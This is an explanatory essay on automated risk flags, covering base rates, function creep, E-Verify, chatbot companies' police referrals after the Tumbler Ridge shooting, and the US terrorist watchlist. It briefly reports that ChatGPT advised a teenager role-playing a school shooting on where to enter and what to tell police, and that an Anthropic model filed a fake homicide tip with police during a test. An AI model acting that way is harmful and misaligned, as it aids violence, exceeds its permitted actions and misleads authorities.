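# Keeping AI Risk Flags Advisory: Human Review and the Spread of Flags into Credit, Watchlists and Gun Access

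## What a risk flag is and how it becomes a decision

A risk flag is a mark, score or alert, produced wholly or partly by an automated system, that singles out a person as a possible risk. The risk may be terrorism, violence or fraud, or simply a name that does not match a government record. Organizations use flags because they cannot look closely at everybody. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) describes how European Union states check air passengers' booking data against databases and preset criteria before the plane lands, so that officers can look into the people the software flags. American courts use pretrial risk scores on more than a million defendants a year, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026).

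Such systems usually come with an assurance that people will use the flag only to decide where to look. This arrangement, in which a person must act before an automated output takes effect, is commonly called a "human in the loop". Whether the assurance means much depends on which of four quite different things happens after the flag.

The mildest response to a flag is a closer look. Someone opens the file, checks that the name belongs to the right person, and may then drop the matter. In a referral, a company or agency passes the case to the police or another authority. A restriction limits what the person can do, as when a bank freezes an account or an airport officer pulls a traveler aside for a search. A denial is an outright refusal of the loan, the flight, the job or the gun. These responses don't always increase in severity in this order, since a referral that brings armed officers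 to the door can be worse than a refused loan. It is therefore useful to have one term, "adverse action", for any step that leaves the flagged person worse off, including arrest.

### Advice and its label

An advisory flag may prompt someone to look further but may not, without new evidence, justify denying, restricting or arresting anyone. A reviewer who opens the case, sees the same score and agrees with it has added no new evidence. An actionable flag is enough, by rule or in practice, to trigger an adverse action.

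The words "in practice" matter because a label only records what somebody intended. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) insist in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution be kept separate. An organization can blur all four while the screen still reads "for information only".

E-Verify, the US federal system employers use to check whether new hires may legally work, shows how an advisory flag can become a decision even under a strict rule. When a worker's details do not match the records, the system issues a "tentative nonconfirmation". The government's guidance page, *Tentative Nonconfirmations*, forbids employers to fire, suspend or underpay the worker, or delay their training, because of this flag. But if the worker does not contest the mismatch, the employer may dismiss them without any new evidence.

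NumbersUSA (2025), a group that campaigns for lower immigration, stresses that no one automatically loses a job over an E-Verify mismatch. In its figures, 1.68% of cases fail to match at first, workers clear up 0.17%, and 1.51% stay unresolved, so about nine mismatches in ten are never fixed. Many of those workers presumably had no right to work and knew it, but not all. The American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify* (2012) cites an evaluation by Westat, a research firm working for the Department of Homeland Security, which found that the system wrongly flagged about 0.8% of authorized workers. About 0.3% got the error corrected and kept their jobs, and the other 0.5% received a final rejection.

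The people in that last group can also be left out of the statistics. Testimony published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats gives an error rate of 0.3% for tentative mismatches, defined as the share of authorized workers who receive a mismatch before the system clears them. That definition excludes workers who gave up or whose employers never passed on the notice.

### Why most flags for rare harms are wrong

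Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning violence. A screening system flags 90% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. Most people would call that system excellent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planning violence (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Not planning violence (9,999,900) | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

The system flags 90 people who have the trait and about 10,000 who do not (false positives). Its precision, the share of flagged people who have the trait, is 90 out of roughly 10,090, or about 0.9%.

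The cause is the base rate, the share of the screened population that has the trait, which here is one in 100,000. When the harm is rare, innocent people so outnumber guilty ones that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones, whatever the software. A system's accuracy is therefore different from the chance that a flagged person is guilty. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* works through a similar case, in which a system has a 1% failure rate but only about 1% of its flags are correct.

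Pollanen uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a tool flags someone with the trait than someone without it. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the example, the ratio is 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900, and the starting odds are 1 to 99,999, so the odds after a flag are only about 1 to 111. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio has to equal the odds against the trait, which means 99 at a base rate of 1% and 99,999 in the example.

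Real tools have ratios far below 900. For violent re-arrest before trial, where base rates in most places run from 2% to 5%, a tool would need a ratio between 19 and 49 for half its flags to be correct. Pollanen puts the ratio for current instruments at about 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4, between 8% and 17% of "high risk for violence" flags are correct. In the best-known public data, on the COMPAS score in Broward County, Florida, 47% of flags are correct, but those data use a broader definition of violent reoffending, with a base rate of 17.3%. At a 3% base rate, 12% of the same score's flags would be correct.

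Recalibration, which rescales the scores so that the stated probabilities match what happens, would not solve this problem, because it keeps people in the same order and so doesn't change the likelihood ratio. A higher cutoff can raise precision, but at these base rates it would have to be so high that the tool missed most of the people it was meant to find. A more serious objection is that the base rate may be too low, because researchers measure it among defendants whom judges released, and those who stayed in jail may have been more dangerous. Pollanen responds by doubling the rate from 3% to 6%, which lowers the required ratio from 32 to about 16, still well out of reach. An underestimated base rate matters even less in the terrorism-style example, where having 1,000 plotters instead of 100 would raise precision only to about 8%.

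E-Verify's false-alarm rate is similar to the one in the example, but its flags are far more likely to be correct. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2019) reports Westat's estimate that 93.7% of workers who received a final rejection in fiscal 2009 were in fact unauthorized. Wrongful rejections were about 0.15% of all cases, slightly more than the 0.1% in the example. Yet precision was around 94%, about a hundred times the example's 0.9%, because far more of the people checked had the trait (at least 2% were unauthorized). If the wrongful rejection rate were 0.5%, the American Immigration Council's higher figure, about one final rejection in five would be wrong, which is bad for the workers concerned but far below the 99 in 100 in the example.

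The rare-harm flag is still useful. It raises the chance that a given person is planning violence from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. That is a very good reason to look into someone, but the chance is still far too low to justify refusing them anything. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) took a similar view of behavioral screening, accepting it at most as a preliminary step toward further investigation. It also warned that methods that work for consumer fraud, where companies have well-structured data and constant practice, would not carry over easily to terrorism.

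Human review does not eliminate false positives, and how much it helps depends on what else the reviewer can find out. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that passenger screening with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year in the EU. EU law requires a person to check every match, but they note that the verified results may still contain false positives.

In the Broward County data, COMPAS also wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants for violence, compared with 4.9% of white defendants. Pollanen attributes this gap to heavy policing, which leaves people with more arrests and other recorded "risk factors" even when they will never commit a violent offense. In a deliberately simple model where two groups offend at equal rates, the difference in policing alone results in a precision of 64% for the less policed group and 11% for the more policed one. The Broward County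 figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

### Four routes from advice to denial

A flag this weak would do limited damage if it only prompted a closer look. But it can become more than a prompt in at least four ways.

One is that reviewers defer to it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it, or to miss what it does not point out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe both errors in aviation and monitoring work, and note that the strength of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the result. Formal authority is a thin protection. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shift a reviewer's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility while the reviewer remains, on paper, the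 one who decides. What is needed is meaningful review, by a person who has the evidence, time, competence and authority to reject the flag. (One might expect the opposite failure with rare harms, since a reviewer who dismissed every flag in the example would be right 99% of the time. That can happen too.)

A flag can also become a decision when it is copied. An agency puts a name on a watchlist, a shared list of people to check, question or refuse when encountered, and the list goes to bodies that never see the evidence. The analyst who made the entry may have known it was a weak lead, but the clerk who receives it sees only a name and a warning. This is scope creep, the spread of a flag to purposes, users or consequences beyond those for which it was made. Scholars mostly call it function creep. Dekkers, writing on Dutch migration control, traces it to the linking of databases. Koops (2021),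 in *The concept of function creep*, stresses that it is hard to notice because each step looks like a small extension, even though the steps add up to a different system. The standard legal defense is purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. In 2008 the National Research Council observed that American law mostly restricted how records were gathered and did much less to restrict how they were used, and it asked Congress to consider limits on use as well.

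A rule or a software setting can also attach a consequence to a flag without any reviewer. On November 28, 2026, a software developer named Noah Dunnagan reported that Google had banned his account, which cut off his email, his photos and the coding tool he was using. According to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, the ban resulted from a false positive in an automated scan. Whoever connects the scan to the ban decides the outcome for everyone the scan will flag, probably without thinking of it that way.

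The last route is blame, because an official who clears a person who later kills someone can expect an inquiry, while one whose system wrongly flags thousands will hear from few of them. Each missed case therefore creates pressure to lower the threshold. Suppose that in the example a lower threshold caught 95 plotters instead of 90, and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else instead of 0.1%. It would catch five more plotters but add 40,000 false flags, and precision would fall to about 0.2%.

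The public may not object to innocent people being flagged. When Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, they estimated that respondents would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% in air travel, which means flagging about one innocent passenger in seven. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, so the estimate may not apply in other countries. The researchers also wondered whether people can properly weigh privacy harms to others.

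Only copying necessarily takes a flag outside its original agency. Deference, automatic consequences and falling thresholds can all develop within one agency while its official purpose stays the same. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) makes a similar distinction for benefit systems, between function creep and a "drift" in which a system keeps its role but increasingly emphasizes one side of it. Purpose limitation does not prevent drift, even when an agency fully complies with it.

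### What to ask about a flag

A flagged person needs redress, meaning a way to learn of an error, contest it and have it corrected. Dunnagan got his account back because senior people at Google spotted the mistake. Other users described appeals that were largely automated and explained little. Redress gets harder with every copy of a flag, because the organization that refuses a loan or a flight may not know why the person is on the list, and the organization that does know may be forbidden to tell them.

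Judging whether a flag has stayed advisory therefore takes more than reading its label. It requires knowing who made the flag and from what evidence, who reviewed it and whether the reviewer could have rejected it, who else received it, what happened to the flagged person as a result, and how that person could contest it.

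## Chatbot conversations flagged to the police

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, scan their users' conversations for signs of violence and report some users to the police, which can lead to officers searching a home. These flags start inside a private company and are based on what someone typed to a chatbot, often without realizing that a person might read it.

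### How a message reaches the police

The fullest public account of the process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). OpenAI first screens what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known material. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange with the conversation around it and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case up for closer study. OpenAI closes the accounts of users who commit what it calls a bannable offense, and tries to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones, though they can appeal.

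Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, rating the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioral experts when the answer is unclear. If they conclude that someone poses an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The software's flag is therefore advisory for police referrals, because people have to judge the case before anyone outside the company hears of it.

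OpenAI's earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, described a simpler version, in which a small team could ban users and refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reports that many users were angry to learn that the company was scanning those conversations at all. OpenAI had disclosed the scanning in the middle of a long post about mental health.

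Anthropic's steps are less well documented. According to the arrest report in a Florida case, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, software looks for key phrases and threatening content, the more severe conversations go to a human team, and the team decides whether to tell the police. Anthropic has also said that it follows concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026). The phrase suggests that staff keep a list of people to monitor, which would be closer to a private watchlist than to a one-off review.

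Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose data to law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The published test is stricter when a government asks for data without legal process, and requires an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death. On this wording, Anthropic seems to have more freedom to volunteer a conversation than to hand one over in response to such a request.

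From the companies' descriptions, reviewers seem to have little information beyond the user's chatbot account. They can often tell a novelist from someone making a threat, but they can't talk to a teacher or find out whether there is a gun in the house. Mother Jones, which interviewed specialists in behavioral threat assessment (judging whether a troubled person is moving toward an attack), notes that chatbot use shows at most part of someone's behavior and circumstances. A reviewer can therefore correct the software's misreading of a conversation but can add much less about the person who wrote it.

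### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a young ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human review. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it because the company's rules reserved referrals for a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI only banned the account.

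OpenAI was also arguing that summer about when, in general, to report users to the police. Mint, an Indian newspaper that also relays the Journal's reporting, describes a meeting where staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referral. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often. The legal team, reportedly echoing chief executive Sam Altman, wanted more privacy for users, and the company warned that unannounced police visits distress young people and their families.

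One of the ten cases involved a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI had reported the student. Employees also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who asked ChatGPT after school to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school, and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. In sessions that lasted hours, ChatGPT gave advice on where to enter the building and what to say when the police arrived. OpenAI's leaders chose not to report him, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence he had committed since.

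On February 10, 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned the British Columbia account, its owner, by then 18, killed two family members at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. Mother Jones reports that local police already knew of other worrying behavior. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

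The software flagged the account, and several of the people who read the messages were alarmed, but managers made the decision, under a rule that required signs of a specific plan. This was therefore not a case of reviewers deferring to a machine. The ban may have been a poor substitute for a referral, because the user learned that someone had noticed her messages but nobody who could have checked on her was informed.

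Hindsight makes the right decision look more obvious than it probably was. According to published descriptions, the Texas teenager gave more concrete signs than the Tumbler Ridge shooter, including real photographs and a map of a real school, but no attack is known to have followed. The comparison is rough because much about the shooter's use of ChatGPT remains unclear. Still, a rule broad enough to cover the shooter would also cover many people like the teenager.

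Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. In a letter responding to them, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 but would refer the same account if it were discovered now. The criteria had become more flexible, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

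OpenAI kept the standard of "imminent and credible risk" but lowered the evidence needed to meet it. O'Leary said only that the change happened "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes and got no answer to similar questions after several requests. The date matters because if OpenAI adopted the new criteria before the shooting, there was a period when it would have referred the account to the police if it had just discovered it, but it did not go back to review it.

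Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed for referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that Solomon described this as agreed, but that OpenAI did not specifically confirm it. The request is understandable, but it fits poorly with a test of imminence, because a threat made eleven months earlier is no longer imminent in any ordinary sense. It also means that a reviewer's decision to dismiss a flag may not be final, since a later and stricter policy can turn the flag into a police matter as long as the company keeps the record.

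### The lawsuits

Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 cases over Tumbler Ridge in the federal court for Northern California. Families filed seven in April, thirty more were filed on September 2, and the province and the local school board filed one on September 21. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, and the demolition and replacement of the school. It alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, but the company's leadership declined. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI had not yet responded on the merits when the province sued. The company wants to argue the cases in British Columbia.

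The central claim, failure to warn law enforcement, relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court. A patient had told his psychotherapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court has applied the duty to an AI company, and the differences are large. A therapist knows the patient and has the training to judge him, and the victim in *Tarasoff* was identifiable. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, whom it knows mainly through what they type. (The therapist in *Tarasoff* had in fact told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go.)

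Another claim, negligent undertaking, is that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting threats and referring them to the police, then did it carelessly. If courts accept this claim, a company could be liable for any flag it reviews and does not refer. Its lawyers would then have reason to favor referring nearly everything, or scanning and promising less. Either response would make careful review harder to sustain.

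Other suits focus more on what chatbots produce than on what companies report to the police, but they also add to the pressure on OpenAI to intervene earlier. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun three minutes before he opened fire. Eight US states sued in October over harm to users, particularly teenagers, according to the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

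### From 15 a year to 200 a quarter

According to Mint, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year before the change. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

The looser criteria are the obvious explanation for the rise, which one would expect after the company was widely blamed for missing a case. But OpenAI also says it has improved its detection of warning signs across long conversations, and people may be using ChatGPT more or writing about violence more. If the company did reassess a year of old flags, some of the 200 could be a backlog that won't recur. The published figure doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

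Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement omits which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many involved threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, and how many users or conversations they came from. OpenAI has also published no count of flags and no error rate, so outsiders can't work out how many flags reviewers dismiss or how often the people reviewers refer are dangerous.

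Most flags for mass attacks are probably wrong, as with other rare harms. The Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, reviewed a list of just over 30 mass-casualty cases involving eleven AI models, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. Even if that list is far from complete, such cases are rare, since ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users. Threats against a former partner are much more common, so referrals for that kind of violence may be right far more often, a difference that a single total for all referrals would hide.

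OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One of them, Rijo recounts, is about a farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of talking to ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

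If the lawyer is right, the omission of the chatbot's replies matters. In the Texas case, ChatGPT's replies carried the fantasy forward, and an investigator who saw only the teenager's messages would have found it hard to tell whether the teenager or the chatbot was leading. A referral should probably include both sides of the exchange, for the same reason that a watchlist entry should be shared with its evidence.

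Ordinary transparency reports do little to fill the gap, because their figures on police access count government requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for January to June 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists none and leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not said which figures it will include. Useful figures would show how many conversations were flagged, how many of those flags led to dismissals, bans or police referrals, and what the police found.

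### What the police found

On August 11, 2026, someone in San Antonio asked "an Anthropic AI chat" about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI alerted police, who arrested a 22-year-old man on a felony charge. On August 14, a man in San Francisco wrote to Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and told the city's police four days later. As of September 4, the police had not arrested or charged him.

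The best-known case began on September 26, when a 30-year-old woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. A message the next day mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and a human reviewer judged the threat credible (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and she faces a felony charge for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. According to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, she told deputies she used Claude as a kind of diary and reportedly denied she meant to attack anyone.

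Anthropic flagged her as someone who might shoot people, but the state does not have to prove that she would have in order to convict her on this charge. The Florida law covers threats sent or posted in any manner in which another person may view them, so the flagged words can themselves be the crime. Anthropic's reviewer may count as that other person. Under a law like this, a flag can be wrong about the danger and still lead to a conviction, and the police need much less new evidence before making an arrest.

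On November 24 a South Korean man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, told the chatbot that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and ship explosives there as cargo. Anthropic told the FBI, which passed the case to the Korean police, and they traced his internet address to an apartment in Namyangju, near Seoul. Officers searched it on December 2 while a special forces unit stood by, according to Freedom Bunker. They found no explosives, accepted that he posed no danger and ended the operation on the spot. He said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026) reports that police were still considering whether a message to a chatbot could support a criminal charge.

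In this case the police treated the flag as advisory, since they left after finding nothing. But the man still had his home searched, and he may yet face charges. The timing is also odd for an emergency, because a man who really had explosives could have used them before officers arrived. Police reportedly said that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately, but officers reached the apartment eight days after the message.

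Any business would report a bomb threat against its own building, so the San Francisco and South Korean cases show little about how Anthropic treats threats against strangers. In both cases, the company judging whether the threat was credible was also the target of the threat, which is a good reason for clear criteria. Anthropic has not publicly said which criteria led it to refer the South Korean conversation, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

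Some referrals look well founded. In March 2026 a Florida man talked to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation.

### What the software can now do on its own

In the same October announcement, OpenAI described measures that take effect long before anyone calls the police (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*; Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*). The table compares them with the older responses and shows whether OpenAI says a person decides before each one takes effect.

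| Response | Trigger | Does a person decide first? |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers on information open to misuse | Warning signs of violence in recent chats | No such step described |
| Chat ended | Signs of fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | No, automatic |
| Account paused for a time | Several chats ended for that reason | Not stated |
| Less weapons information for teenagers | Software estimates that the user is under 18 | No, but adults can prove their age |
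| Account closed | Violation of the rules on violence | Yes |
| Parents alerted | Teen's account closed (since July) or paused (planned) | Depends on who closed or paused it |
| Police notified | Imminent and credible risk to others | Yes |

The first two responses act on a flag without human review. The software classifies someone as fixated on violence and then ends the conversation. This is a mild restriction, and the user can start another chat. Automation is easy to defend when the consequences are this small. ChatGPT should not have to wait for a human reviewer before declining to describe how to modify a rifle.

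The measures also address a real weakness. In April 2026 a reporter for Mother Jones asked ChatGPT how to keep an AR-15 from jamming and mentioned plans to practice "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". ChatGPT gave detailed tips and some encouragement. A system that became more cautious after such a remark would be an improvement, and it would cause an innocent sport shooter only some inconvenience.

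The pause needs more care because small automatic steps can add up to a large one. Suppose a 15-year-old is writing a violent story. The software ends several chats, the account is paused, and, once the planned alerts exist, the parents get a message that their child repeatedly discussed violence. If OpenAI automates the pause as well, the parents could get that message without anyone at the company having read the story. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) describes the existing alert, which is safer in this respect because it follows the closure of an account, and according to OpenAI's April post, accounts are closed after human review. Parents often know things about a teenager that OpenAI doesn't, so they may be better able than the police to interpret a warning. But some will overreact, and a few may be the reason the child is angry.

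Automatic alerts can also miss conversations they should catch. The nonprofit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. These subjects differ from violence against others, but the finding is a reason to doubt that automatic alerts will be dependable.

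Automatic steps can also influence human review. A reviewer who sees that ChatGPT has already ended five chats on an account may treat them as five pieces of evidence, when the same classifier could have made the same mistake five times.

Restrictions that apply to everyone avoid having to judge individual users. OpenAI is limiting what ChatGPT provides about past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attackers got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Historians and reporters lose access to some information, but no one is flagged. There seems to be room for more restrictions of this kind, since HeadTopics reports that the think tank Tech Against Terrorism found ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models.

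So far, neither company describes a process that lets software contact the police on its own, but it has happened by accident. According to Freedom Bunker, one of Anthropic's models filed a fake homicide tip with the Philadelphia police during an automated test in July 2026, and the company told them about it 81 days later.

### Whether companies should have to report

The case for a duty to report is strongest where the police know something that the company doesn't. In Tumbler Ridge the police were aware of other worrying behavior and OpenAI had the conversations. Neither may have been enough alone, but two independent warnings about the same person are much stronger than one. A proper use of an advisory flag is to prompt officers to check for earlier incidents, talk to the family or, where the law allows, ask a court to remove guns from the home. It is less clear that a referral in June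 2025 would have prevented the shooting, since that depends on what the police would have done with it over the next eight months.

But each mistaken visit harms a person who in most cases was never going to hurt anyone. Armed officers at the door can badly frighten a family, and a teenager in crisis may conclude that confiding in anything is dangerous. If people learn that a diary entry can lead to an arrest, some will stop writing such things to chatbots. Those who were only venting will lose an outlet, and detection will become less effective because the users with the most to hide have the most reason to go quiet or switch to a model that nobody monitors. The size of this chilling effect is uncertain.

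A legal duty that penalized companies for failing to report, but not for mistaken reports, would also lead a cautious company to send the police nearly every doubtful case. US law already requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Much of that material is illegal whatever the user intended, and software can match known images. Judging a violent message usually means guessing what the writer will do, so reports of such messages under a similar duty would be much less reliable.

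YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that the police would be "inundated" if the platform reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's lawyer was openly skeptical. Hate speech is a far broader category than credible threats, and 200 referrals a quarter, spread across many countries, would not overwhelm the police. But the Southport killer's history is a reason not to rely on the number of referrals. People had referred him to Prevent, the British counter-extremism program, three times before the attack, and the inquiry found that the authorities could and should have stopped him.

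Governments have so far mostly threatened to act. In February 2026 Canadian ministers said that if OpenAI did not change its protocols quickly, they would legislate the changes through two planned bills on privacy and online harms, according to The Logic. British Columbia's attorney general has proposed amending the Criminal Code to ensure that people are accountable for what AI does. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, as Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports. The Florida proposal, as Law360 describes it, addresses a chatbot's role in a crime rather than a company's duty to report users.

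Soon after the shooting, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that transparency should come before police reporting. Transparency alone would not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge. But a legislature that set a reporting threshold now would not know how many flags the companies already review, or how many of the people they report turn out to be dangerous.

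## The United States terrorist watchlist

An entry on the US terrorist watchlist can reach thousands of agencies and remain visible to them for years, whereas a chatbot company's referral is a single message about one person. The order of work also differs, because people first decide who goes on the list, and software then flags matches among air passengers, visa applicants and stopped drivers.

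The FBI's Threat Screening Center keeps the watchlist, which is officially called the Terrorist Screening Dataset. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, nine federal agencies kept twelve separate lists, according to reporting by the journalist Ken Klippenstein summarized in Common Dreams' *'She's Lying'* (2026). President George W. Bush ordered the lists merged in 2003. The argument for merging them was strong, because the CIA had known that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda but did not get them onto a watchlist until late August 2001.

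### How a name gets on the list

Intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement nominate people they suspect of links to terrorism. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the process in its August 2025 report *Terrorist Watchlist*. Nominations for international terrorism go to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a larger, classified database of suspects. Only the FBI can nominate someone whose suspected links are purely domestic. In both cases, the Threat Screening Center makes the final decision on whether to add the name.

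The usual standard for adding someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion. The nominating agency must point to specific information that, taken as a whole, makes it reasonable to suspect that the person has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism, or in preparing or aiding it. American police need about the same level of suspicion to stop someone briefly on the street, and more to make an arrest. But a watchlist entry can last for years, while a street stop usually ends within minutes, so evidence that justifies a stop may be weak grounds for a listing.

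Researchers from the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, are more critical in Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. They argue that an agency can nominate a person who might meet the criteria but probably does not. The agency can also consider race, religion or national origin, as long as this is not the only reason for the nomination.

| Part of the list | Who is on it | Main effects on US citizens and permanent residents |
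|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Suspects who also pose a threat of terrorism to aircraft, the homeland or US government sites abroad, or who are able to carry out a violent attack | Cannot board flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Suspects who meet further, secret criteria | Extra airport screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | Suspects who do not meet the Selectee criteria | Much the same as the Selectee List |
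| Other known or suspected terrorists | The default group for suspects | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | Associates of suspects, without reasonable suspicion about the associates themselves | Citizens may lose faster airport screening, and permanent residents may face closer immigration checks |

The nominating agency, then the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI, and finally the Threat Screening Center each review a nomination before the name goes on the list. That is more human review than most risk flags get. The reviewers have the authority to reject a nomination and presumably know the subject well, but nobody asks the person for an explanation, so they see only one side. Several people reading the same file can catch a missing birth date or a weak argument, but they will often miss a false claim from an informant.

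### One record, many recipients

Suppose the FBI has put a permanent resident in Texas on the watchlist, but not on the No Fly List. When she books a flight, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares her details with its part of the list and may order extra screening. The airline learns how to treat her but doesn't see the evidence. If she applies for citizenship, an immigration officer may see the match. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*, officials may also see it if she applies for a credential to work at a port, and military bases screen visitors against the list. If she tries to buy a gun, the match alone does not block the sale. Visa officers also check applicants against the list, and some foreign governments receive records under sharing agreements.

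Her record also goes into the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police search during traffic stops. If an officer reports a match, the Threat Screening Center checks it and, if it is confirmed, notifies the local fusion center, a state-run office where agencies pool information about threats. Staff there often look her up in other databases and pass on what they find. The notice can describe her car and give the reason for the stop, such as a broken taillight, and those details may become part of an intelligence product.

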